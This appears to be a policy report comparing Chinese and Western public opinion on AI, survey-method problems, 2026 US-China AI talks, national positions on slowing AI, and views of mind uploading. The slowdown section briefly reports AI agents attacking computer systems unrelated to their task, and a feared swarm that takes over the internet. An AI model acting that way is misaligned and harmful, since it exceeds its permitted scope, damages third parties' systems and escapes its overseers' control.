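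Gallup's newest results are much more positive than Pew's. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. The two pollsters covered different countries, but question format probably explains some of the difference. Lau and Nugroho (2026), in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, explain that when Gallup tested a question that made people choose between "hopeful" and "worried", many objected that they felt both. Gallup switched to separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling, and it asked about attitudes only among people who had heard of AI. Since question format probably affects the results, China and the West can be compared safely only within a single survey.

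| Survey | Countries | Subject | Includes China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | 47 | Trust, benefits, risks, regulation | Yes, mainland only |
| Ipsos in Stanford HAI, 2025 | 30, plus China | Excitement, nervousness, jobs | Yes, but not on every question |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 7 | Preferred kinds of regulation | Yes |
| Jungherr and colleagues, January 2026 | 9 | Military AI | Yes |
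| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 25 | Concern and excitement | No |
| Public First in GZERO Media, 2026 | 15 | Main worries for the next five years | No |
| YouGov | 9 | Effects on jobs, health care and daily life | No |
| Gallup in Chalfant, 2026 | 37 | Positive and negative feelings | Unclear |

### What could explain the gap

The gap predates ChatGPT. The Melbourne team had surveyed 17 of the same countries in late 2022, just before OpenAI released it. On a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant that benefits outweighed risks, China averaged 5.4 and the United States 4.0. Two years later the averages were 5.2 and 3.7.

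In 2022 the average worry score was 2.6 in both the United States and China. By 2024 it had risen to 3.0 in the United States and fallen to 2.4 in China, the only one of the 17 countries where it fell. The team interviewed different people each time and compared only their answers about AI in general, in health care and in human resources, so small changes may mean little. But a good explanation has to account for both a long-standing difference in views of AI's benefits and a newer difference in worry.

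**Economic growth.** People who have watched technology make their country richer may expect AI to do the same. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest something like this to explain why people in China and India care less than others about putting safety ahead of innovation. The Melbourne data broadly fit this idea, since 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. But individual countries fit it poorly. Nigeria scored 5.3 on the balance of benefits and risks, higher than China's 5.1 in the full 2024 survey, although Nigerian incomes have stagnated for about a decade. Poland, whose economy has grown quickly for thirty years, scored only 4.2. Optimism can also fall quickly in a developing country, as in Brazil, where the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71% to 44% in two years.

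**Practical uses.** According to the *New York Times* article, Chinese companies have concentrated on everyday applications, while leading American ones have pursued more abstract goals such as artificial general intelligence. Most of China's leading models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to get people to download their apps. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, said that people find AI useful and that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. The surveys support the claim that people find AI useful. In the Melbourne study, 82% of respondents in China said they had experienced or seen benefits from AI. In the Ipsos survey, 78% said it would save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

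But more use doesn't reliably produce more optimism. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft estimates that put Ireland and France among the five countries where the largest share of people use AI. Both scored 3.7 on the balance of benefits and risks, the same as the United States, which ranked 21st for use. Gallup found that Americans, especially young adults, became less enthusiastic about AI in 2026 even as businesses put it into more products.

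It is also unclear whether people in China use AI more. Microsoft estimates in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) that 16.4% of people in China use AI, compared with 31.3% of working-age Americans and 17.8% of working-age people worldwide. In the Melbourne survey, 93% of Chinese employees said they used AI at work. Microsoft's estimate is probably much too low, because it relies mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products and lacks consolidated data for China. The Melbourne figure is probably much too high, since 89% of Chinese employees already said they used AI at work in late 2022, before ChatGPT existed, compared with 37% of Americans. Either the Chinese respondents were unusually technical, or they counted many things as AI that Americans did not.

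**Official and media messaging.** Chinese officials present AI as an answer to unequal health care and an ageing workforce. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The *New York Times* reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. Such messaging could help explain why worry fell in China while it rose in the other 16 countries, but nobody has tested the effect directly, for example by comparing people who saw the censored posts with people who didn't. Xi Jinping has also warned that AI must not "spiral out of control", so the government's message is not uniformly positive.

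Differences within the West make it more plausible that the media influence opinions of AI. YouGov found English-speaking countries consistently more negative about AI than Western European ones, though all nine countries are democracies with a free press. People who share a language share news, films and social media, which may spread similar attitudes to AI.

**Trust in government.** In China, 69% of respondents thought current AI safeguards were sufficient, while 43% across all 47 countries thought current laws were adequate. Gillespie and colleagues found that confidence in laws, safeguards and institutions had the strongest statistical influence on whether a person trusted AI, although they warn that a survey taken at one time can't prove causation. Ipsos's results support this only weakly. Singapore had the highest share of people who trusted their government to regulate AI (81%) and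 Japan had one of the lowest (32%), yet the two were only 0.3 points apart on the Melbourne scale of benefits and risks. China and the United States were 1.4 points apart. Stanford HAI's chart of trust in government has no figure for China, so it can't be used to compare China with other countries.

None of these explanations is enough alone. Messaging and trust in government best fit the timing of the change in worry. Practical uses probably explain some of the older difference in views about AI's benefits, but use is measured too poorly to show how much.

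### Why optimists want the state to regulate

People in China are enthusiastic about AI, but a large majority also want it regulated. On Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale, agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.59 in China, the highest of their seven countries, followed by 5.54 in Britain and 5.40 in the United States. In the Melbourne survey, however, 63% of people in China thought regulation was necessary, compared with 70% worldwide. Together, the surveys don't show that the majority for regulation is larger in China than elsewhere.

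Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment to find out what kind of regulation people wanted. Each of 14,239 respondents saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals aimed for either safety or innovation, were written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were assigned at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one raised the chance that people would choose a proposal.

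Across the seven countries, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. In China this preference was so weak that it could have been chance (p = 0.072). But Chinese respondents preferred governments to firms more strongly than people in any other country did. They also preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

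These results make sense if people in China see regulation as a way for AI to spread safely under state supervision. Many people in the United States want regulation because they think the government has failed to provide it, while most people in China think they already have it. That belief doesn't depend much on knowing the rules. In China, 69% called the safeguards sufficient but only 49% were aware of any AI regulations or policies, so at least a fifth of respondents approved of the safeguards without being aware of any.

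If Beijing ordered a pause, the public would probably accept it. People who trust the state to judge what is safe have reason to believe it when it says something is unsafe, and they could keep using the apps they like if the training of frontier models stopped. But they would be unlikely to demand a pause themselves, since most see little that needs fixing. The government would also have to explain why it was holding back a technology it had promised would create "higher-quality, beautiful lives". Because people prefer national rules, they would probably accept a pause more readily as Chinese policy than as a treaty obligation with foreign inspectors, regardless of Beijing's diplomatic position.

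### Who answers the surveys

The Chinese results come from online panels, which miss people who are rarely online in every country but miss more of them in China. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their Chinese respondents were more urban than the population. Only 10% were over 65, compared with the 17% expected in a representative sample. Some 76% had a degree, while China's 2020 census counted about 15% of the whole population, including children, as having any college education.

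This almost certainly makes China look more optimistic than it is, since young people, graduates and high earners trusted AI more across the whole Melbourne survey. The differences between countries remained when the team controlled for age and education, but the team didn't control for living in a city. Statistical adjustment can also only reweight the people who answered, and older farmers who take online surveys may have little in common with those who don't.

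Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese sample was somewhat better. They set quotas for education as well as age and gender, so only 46% of the sample was highly educated, and they weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalance. But they and the Melbourne team both recruited through the panel company Dynata, so where the two studies agree about China, they may reflect the same biases in its panel. Ipsos, a more independent check, also found unusually high excitement in China.

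### Whether the questions mean the same thing

The Melbourne team had one set of translators translate the questionnaire into each language and another translate it back into English. This method catches wrong words but is worse at catching correct translations that bring different things to mind. Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, but none in China, to find out what they thought its draft questions meant. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them, so Gallup named specific tools instead, with different examples for each country.

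A question about elections in the Melbourne survey shows why answers are hard to compare across countries. In China, 58% said they were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. Chinese voters directly elect only low-level local delegates, and the Communist Party controls who stands. Some respondents may have been thinking of elections abroad, and others may have understood "elections" quite differently from Americans.

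Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with pollsters' statements, may also vary by country. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than respondents in any other country did, even when the proposals contradicted one another. The researchers attribute this to response style rather than real enthusiasm. Chinese answers on the need for regulation were also unusually close together, with a standard deviation of 1.00 compared with 1.59 in the United States. China's first place on that question may therefore partly reflect a habit of giving moderately high scores.

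Acquiescence can't fully explain the Chinese answers, because China also showed one of the weakest preferences for safety over innovation when people had to choose between two proposals and couldn't agree with both. The British, German and American preferences were the strongest. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference either. Lundgren and Tallberg included a trick question to catch people who weren't reading, and 31% failed it in China, compared with 44% in the United States.

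The survey by Jungherr and colleagues also suggests that people in China didn't approve of every use of AI. It covered six military uses, from decision support to fully autonomous killing. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular in all nine countries, including China, and the countries differed only moderately.

### How a list experiment estimates hidden opinion

Preference falsification is harder to detect than acquiescence, because someone who hides an opinion from a pollster won't admit to hiding it. Political scientists estimate how common it is with list experiments, which let people express a view without revealing it individually. Suppose researchers want to know how many people really think their government keeps AI safe:

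1. They divide 2,000 people at random into two groups of 1,000.
2. They show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and ask how many are true for them, but not which ones. The average answer is 2.1.
3. They show the second group the same four statements and a fifth: "I think the government keeps AI safe." The average answer is 2.6.
4. Chance alone decided who was in which group, so the four harmless statements should add about 2.1 in both. The extra 0.5 must come from the fifth statement, which means that about 50% of people agree with it.
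5. They ask another group the sensitive question directly. If 80% say yes, about 30% of people probably gave an answer they didn't believe.

The method has weaknesses. Anyone who answers "five" reveals their opinion, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all or none of them. People may also count carelessly when a list is longer, which lowers the second average and looks like hidden dissent. The results are also imprecise. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement around the average, the 50% in this example has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, more than three times that of the direct question with 1,000 respondents.

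List experiments in China have found that many people conceal their political views. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard even the lower figures as an upper limit on real support, because some people may still be afraid to answer honestly in a list experiment. In an earlier online survey, *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

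Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI in China. People there readily call AI risky, which is much safer than criticising the Party. In the Melbourne survey, 67% said they were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 51% said they had experienced or seen some. So people who say AI's benefits outweigh its risks are probably being fairly honest. The 69% who called current safeguards sufficient gave a more doubtful answer, because that question comes close to asking people to grade the government.

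Messaging can change what people believe, while falsification means they misreport it, so the two also need to be treated separately. Someone who is optimistic because censors removed the bad news is still optimistic, and would answer a list experiment the same way. That optimism might fade if the news got out, but it is a real opinion for now, so recording it is not a measurement error.

### How much of the gap could be an artefact

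The arithmetic below shows how much these problems could shrink the 34-point gap between China and the United States. The assumptions are illustrative and treat the American figure of 35% as correct.

| Assumption about China | Share who think benefits outweigh risks | Gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The survey is accurate | 69% | 34 points |
| 10% of all respondents overstated their optimism | 59% | 24 points |
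| Half of adults resemble the panel, and the rest answer like Americans | 52% | 17 points |
| Both of these problems | 47% | 12 points |
| Both, but 25% overstated their optimism | About 40% | About 5 points |

Poor sampling is very unlikely to have created the whole gap. If the panel resembles half of Chinese adults, the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks would have to be just 1% in the other half to bring the national figure down to the American one. If the panel represents only a third of adults, the share among the rest would have to be 18%, about half the American level. Rural and older people in China may well be less keen on AI than urban graduates, but there is no evidence that they are that much more hostile to it than Americans.

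The last row shows that sampling and falsification together could bring the gap close to zero, but only if people exaggerate their optimism about AI as much as they exaggerate their support for the Party. That assumption seems too pessimistic. In the more believable middle rows, between 10 and 22 of the 34 points could be an artefact, which would leave a real difference of 12 to 24 points. A survey that reached rural households in person and included a list experiment on AI would narrow that range considerably.

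## What have governments said about slowing AI?

A moratorium requires governments to agree, regardless of public opinion. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in person twice in two months, but neither publicly proposed a halt. President Trump argued against slowing down at all. President Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control, a condition developers could in principle meet without slowing down.

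### From the slowdown call to the Shenzhen summit

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet. The essay proposed three steps:

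1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

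Anthropic committed itself to the first step unilaterally. None of the steps is an AI pause, and Amodei wrote that companies would keep training models and making technical progress. He hoped to gain perhaps a year or two for work on alignment. A follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposed legislating speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. The year's most prominent call to slow down therefore came from an opponent of a moratorium, and it sought only a small fraction of the time that human brain emulation would probably need.

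Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed with Amodei. Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Others distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

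On the Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents these remarks as a response to the chief executives. Leicht and Singer write that Beijing rejected the idea of slowing AI, but in his published remarks Guo only condemned the alarm around the proposal and did not say whether China would ever accept a slowdown.

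Trump was much clearer, playing down the need to slow. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland that month. Shortly before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he would go on opposing guardrails, though the phrase could almost describe a freeze. Xi said at the summit that people could and should keep AI's development "always under human control".

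At the summit, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed the warning channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan four days earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of those talks.

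Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", therefore doesn't mean that officials are discussing AI that outperforms humans. The White House said China had agreed to use the new term too. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one still refers to an "AI Dialogue". The two texts otherwise match closely, and neither mentions the pace of development.

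The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that might hold AI back, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did reach an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work.

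BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also settled on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without defining it. These guardrails may just be another description of the military understanding. Reuters' account of Bessent's remarks, published in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions human involvement and "other safeguards" but lists no limits on civilian AI.

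### Has the dialogue met?

China's commerce ministry said American and Chinese officials held their "first dialogue" on AI during September's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, but Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

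The September session came just before the leaders formally set up the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to a "next round" in November, so the Chinese government seems to count the September session as the first round.

It is less certain that the November round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Neither government is known to have announced a separate meeting of officials, though either could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

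The incident channel is also still mostly a plan. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The governments haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue were modest. In a speech quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A moratorium would require both governments to count each other's chips and admit each other's inspectors. The dialogue could be a first step towards that, because officials who have never exchanged a warning are unlikely to agree on inspections, but it could also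 continue for years without going further.

### Rules, a slowdown or a halt

The table separates support for safety rules, support for slowing AI, and willingness to accept a treaty that stops development, because a government can hold one of these positions without the next. For most governments other than those of the US and China, the table relies on laws and declarations that predate the call for a slowdown.

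| Government | Safety rules | Slowdown | Binding halt | Public opinion on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (president) | Voluntary accord with companies | Opposed | Opposed, along with global regulation | More cautious than the president |
| China | Binding rules for public AI services; wants global governance | Not endorsed; condemned "fear-mongering" | Not endorsed | Similar to the government in 2023–24 |
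| European Union | Binding duties for the largest models | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | More cautious in the countries polled |
| United Kingdom | State testing with companies' cooperation | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | More cautious |
| Japan | Mostly voluntary | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | No figure |
| South Korea | Binding, with light penalties | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | No figure |
| India | Mostly voluntary guidelines | Prefers innovation to restraint | Not endorsed | No figure |
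| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Signed an international safety declaration | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | No figure |
| Russia | Mostly voluntary | Putin has called a ban impossible | Not endorsed | No figure |

None of these governments had asked for a binding halt before September, and none is known to have done so since. But they disagree much less about whether AI is dangerous than about what they should give up because of the danger. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States, China and every other government in the table except Russia signed it.

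### The United States

The Trump administration wants companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks companies for four levels of checks on their AI, among them evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which does not make it legally binding. It mentions possible future laws, so a stricter policy remains open. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

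Trump's opposition to global rules predates anything Xi proposed in Shenzhen. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The main reason is rivalry with China. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which cyberattackers are using.

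The administration is willing to slow AI in China, though. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A joint halt would therefore require Washington to reverse two policies, by slowing American developers and by working with China to control computing power.

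President Trump is less cautious than most Americans about the pace of AI. He is closer to them on a halt, since most voters prefer mandatory safety standards to a ban, but those standards would still go further than the voluntary ones the White House has offered. Trump's own voters are closely divided over slowing AI, so he has less reason to worry about the national majority than another president might.

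Some members of Congress want a halt. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, is the clearest proposal for a binding halt from legislators in any country a moratorium needs. It has not become law and is very unlikely to under Trump, who could veto it. Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override him. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. *Reason*, an American magazine, reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is closer to Amodei's speed limits, and it might attract legislators who would never vote for a pause.

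Even if Congress passed the full bill, it would not create a global moratorium, since American law can't stop developers in China. A treaty would normally need the president to negotiate it and two thirds of the Senate to approve it, so public pressure on Congress could bring about a domestic pause, but not an international one unless the president wanted it too.

### China

Chinese official texts support safety rules more consistently than American ones do. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI services that could influence public opinion. These rules are partly censorship, because they require AI output to respect "core socialist values". Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, also lists loss of human control among the risks of AI.

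Abroad, China presents itself as a supporter of international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for risk-based testing and for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can represent Chinese researchers abroad but has no legal power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

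Beijing may be open to limits on AI. Xi raised human control at both autumn summits, while Trump resisted new guardrails. After the leaders' first meeting of the year, in Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI as promising. China's government already licenses AI services, so it would also find it easier than most to order a handful of companies to stop. But Xi has not publicly linked "human control" to a limit on computing power or to a date by which anyone should stop, and a country could use the phrase while training ever larger models.

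The second reading is that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind. The 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected tighter American controls to follow, and the Commerce Department's new restrictions came eight weeks later.

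Amodei's essay would also have given Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. It says that pacing could protect America's lead, and the November follow-up recommends coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American policy would slow China much more than American companies would slow themselves.

These readings are compatible. China's statements fit a government that would accept limits if they applied equally and left its industry room to grow, but would refuse any that preserved the American lead. If so, we can infer little from its statements about human control about whether it would sign a moratorium. A better test would be an offer to relax chip controls in exchange for a verified joint slowdown. The United States has not publicly made such an offer, and officials couldn't explore one in the September talks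 because chip controls were excluded.

The Chinese government seems to agree with its public about AI more than the American government does with its own. The Chinese government and public have both preferred regulation to a pause, and state messaging probably explains some of this agreement. They differ more over where rules should come from, with the public preferring national regulation and the government promoting global governance. This difference may matter little, since Beijing doesn't need voters' approval for a treaty and has so far promoted global governance without accepting foreign control over its own developers.

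### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has the strictest binding rules for advanced AI among the Western powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

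But the Act regulates how companies develop and sell such models and doesn't set a maximum size. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs a tenth the size of those the EU regulates. A company could also obey a Commission order by withdrawing its model from Europe and continue training a larger one elsewhere.

EU leaders have talked about extreme risks from AI but still pushed for faster development. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated AI researchers' warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation by companies that make general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers. In February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. That November, the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules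 for high-risk uses.

British governments have changed their emphasis in a similar way. Rishi Sunak's government organised the Bletchley summit and founded the first state AI safety institute, but Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025, the Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China, France and India signed. The institute can still study dangerous capabilities in detail, but companies mostly give it access voluntarily.

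In Britain, France, Germany and Spain, more people wanted developers to hold back than wanted more powerful models. Their governments have instead regulated AI and invested in it, probably partly because European leaders fear depending on American and Chinese technology more than voters do. A halt would keep Europe behind both countries. But most of the companies it stopped would be American or Chinese, so Europe would lose fewer frontier models than either country. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a halt, European governments would have little to gain by refusing to join, and joining would bring their policies closer to what their voters want.

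### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan and South Korea joined the Bletchley Declaration and have passed AI laws, but both governments treat AI mainly as an industry to build. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets out government policy and asks companies to cooperate, but includes no fines for those that don't. Japan also led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.

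South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large models to manage the risks of those systems throughout their life. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposed fines, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set their own limits for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those limits. This resembles a conditional halt. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI. But the promise is voluntary and each company decides what counts as too dangerous, so it could fail when a company most wanted to continue. Governments could turn it into law by setting a common limit and appointing an outside judge, both of which a moratorium would require.

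India is more openly sceptical of restraint. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" as a principle and conclude that the country does not yet need a separate AI law. The government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title, and the change to "impact" reflects India's interest in what AI can do for poorer countries. Indian officials have reason to be sceptical, since a halt would keep the benefits of the most advanced development in countries that already have it.

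Without polls on a pause, it isn't possible to say how far these three governments differ from their publics, but India's position fits the weak preference for safety over innovation that Lundgren and Tallberg found there. In Japan, low public trust in the government to regulate AI may make it harder for officials to win support for strict rules, including a pause.

### The Gulf states and Russia

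The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration, and two Emirati organisations, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, joined the companies' promise in Seoul. But both countries are also investing heavily in AI. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, the same month. A halt would leave both governments with expensive data centres that they could use only for existing models. Still, they would find it hard to refuse a halt if the United States wanted one, because they need American licences to buy the chips.

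Russia has shown the least interest in limits. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a view very close to Trump's. In 2023 he said that AI could not be banned and that Russia should try to lead in it. Russia also opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, a much narrower technology. In December 2024 it voted with Belarus and North Korea against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons that 166 countries supported, although the resolution only set up further talks. Since Russia rejected those talks, it seems unlikely to volunteer for inspections of its data centres.

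Public opinion probably matters less in Russia and the Gulf, so economic and military interests are a better guide to what their leaders would sign.

### The governments left out

Washington and Beijing's dialogue leaves out other countries, which have complained for years that a few powers make the rules for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, belonged to none. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the New Delhi summit in 2026 that a handful of countries should not decide the future of AI.

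China uses this complaint in its own diplomacy. Guo's response to the slowdown call asked for "open and inclusive" development for all, and at its Shanghai conference in July 2026 China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. Yet China has also agreed to a private channel with Washington, which is more exclusive than the groups it criticises. It takes part because only the United States can ease American chip controls.

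Two governments negotiating alone can share intelligence about dangerous models more easily than a larger group can, and other states could join later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in much the same way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on most of its text before they opened it for signature in 1968, and nearly every country eventually joined. But India refused because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device. A moratorium written only by Washington and Beijing could meet the same objection, especially if it let them keep the most advanced existing models while poorer countries had to stop before they had built any.

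## What do people think of mind uploading, and in which countries has anyone asked?

Published studies of attitudes to mind uploading come from only three identifiable countries: the United States, Finland and Britain. Two more samples came from an international survey website, and the researchers did not report where the participants lived. The American public leans against uploading. The Finnish and British samples are too small or too unusual to show public opinion in either country, and no survey appears to compare countries. Of the six governments whose refusal would most damage a moratorium, only the American one has survey evidence of what its own public thinks about uploading.

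### Two national surveys in the United States

At least one survey has asked the same people about an AI pause and about uploading, in separate questions. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the answers of 1,099 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023, weighted to match the census. The survey is part of the AIMS series, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the moral status of animals and AI.

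*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% of respondents opposed the future use of advanced technology to upload human minds into computers. They were asked to agree or disagree with a statement of support, and because people tend to agree with statements put to them, opposition may look a little lower than it is. Before another question, the researchers told respondents that supporters think uploaded people could live longer, use fewer resources and be better able to improve the world, while opponents think they would no longer be truly human and would neglect the real world. Pauketat and colleagues describe the overall result as general opposition.

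In the same survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. If about 41% did not oppose uploading, between 10% and 41% supported the pause without opposing uploading. That range is approximate, because the uploading figure probably leaves out people who had no opinion. The Sentience Institute has published the data, so anyone could calculate the actual overlap, but that wouldn't show how many people would accept a pause for the sake of uploading.

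The answers about bans are less favorable to emulation. Support was 63% for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, 71% for a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72% for a global ban on robot-human hybrids. Neither "AI-enhanced humans" nor "robot-human hybrids" exactly describes emulated people, but the results suggest that many Americans who fear superintelligence would not welcome altered humans as the alternative. In 2021, 63% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, according to the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. That survey put more emphasis on ethics and the 2023 survey put more on risk, so the increase may not be a real change of opinion.

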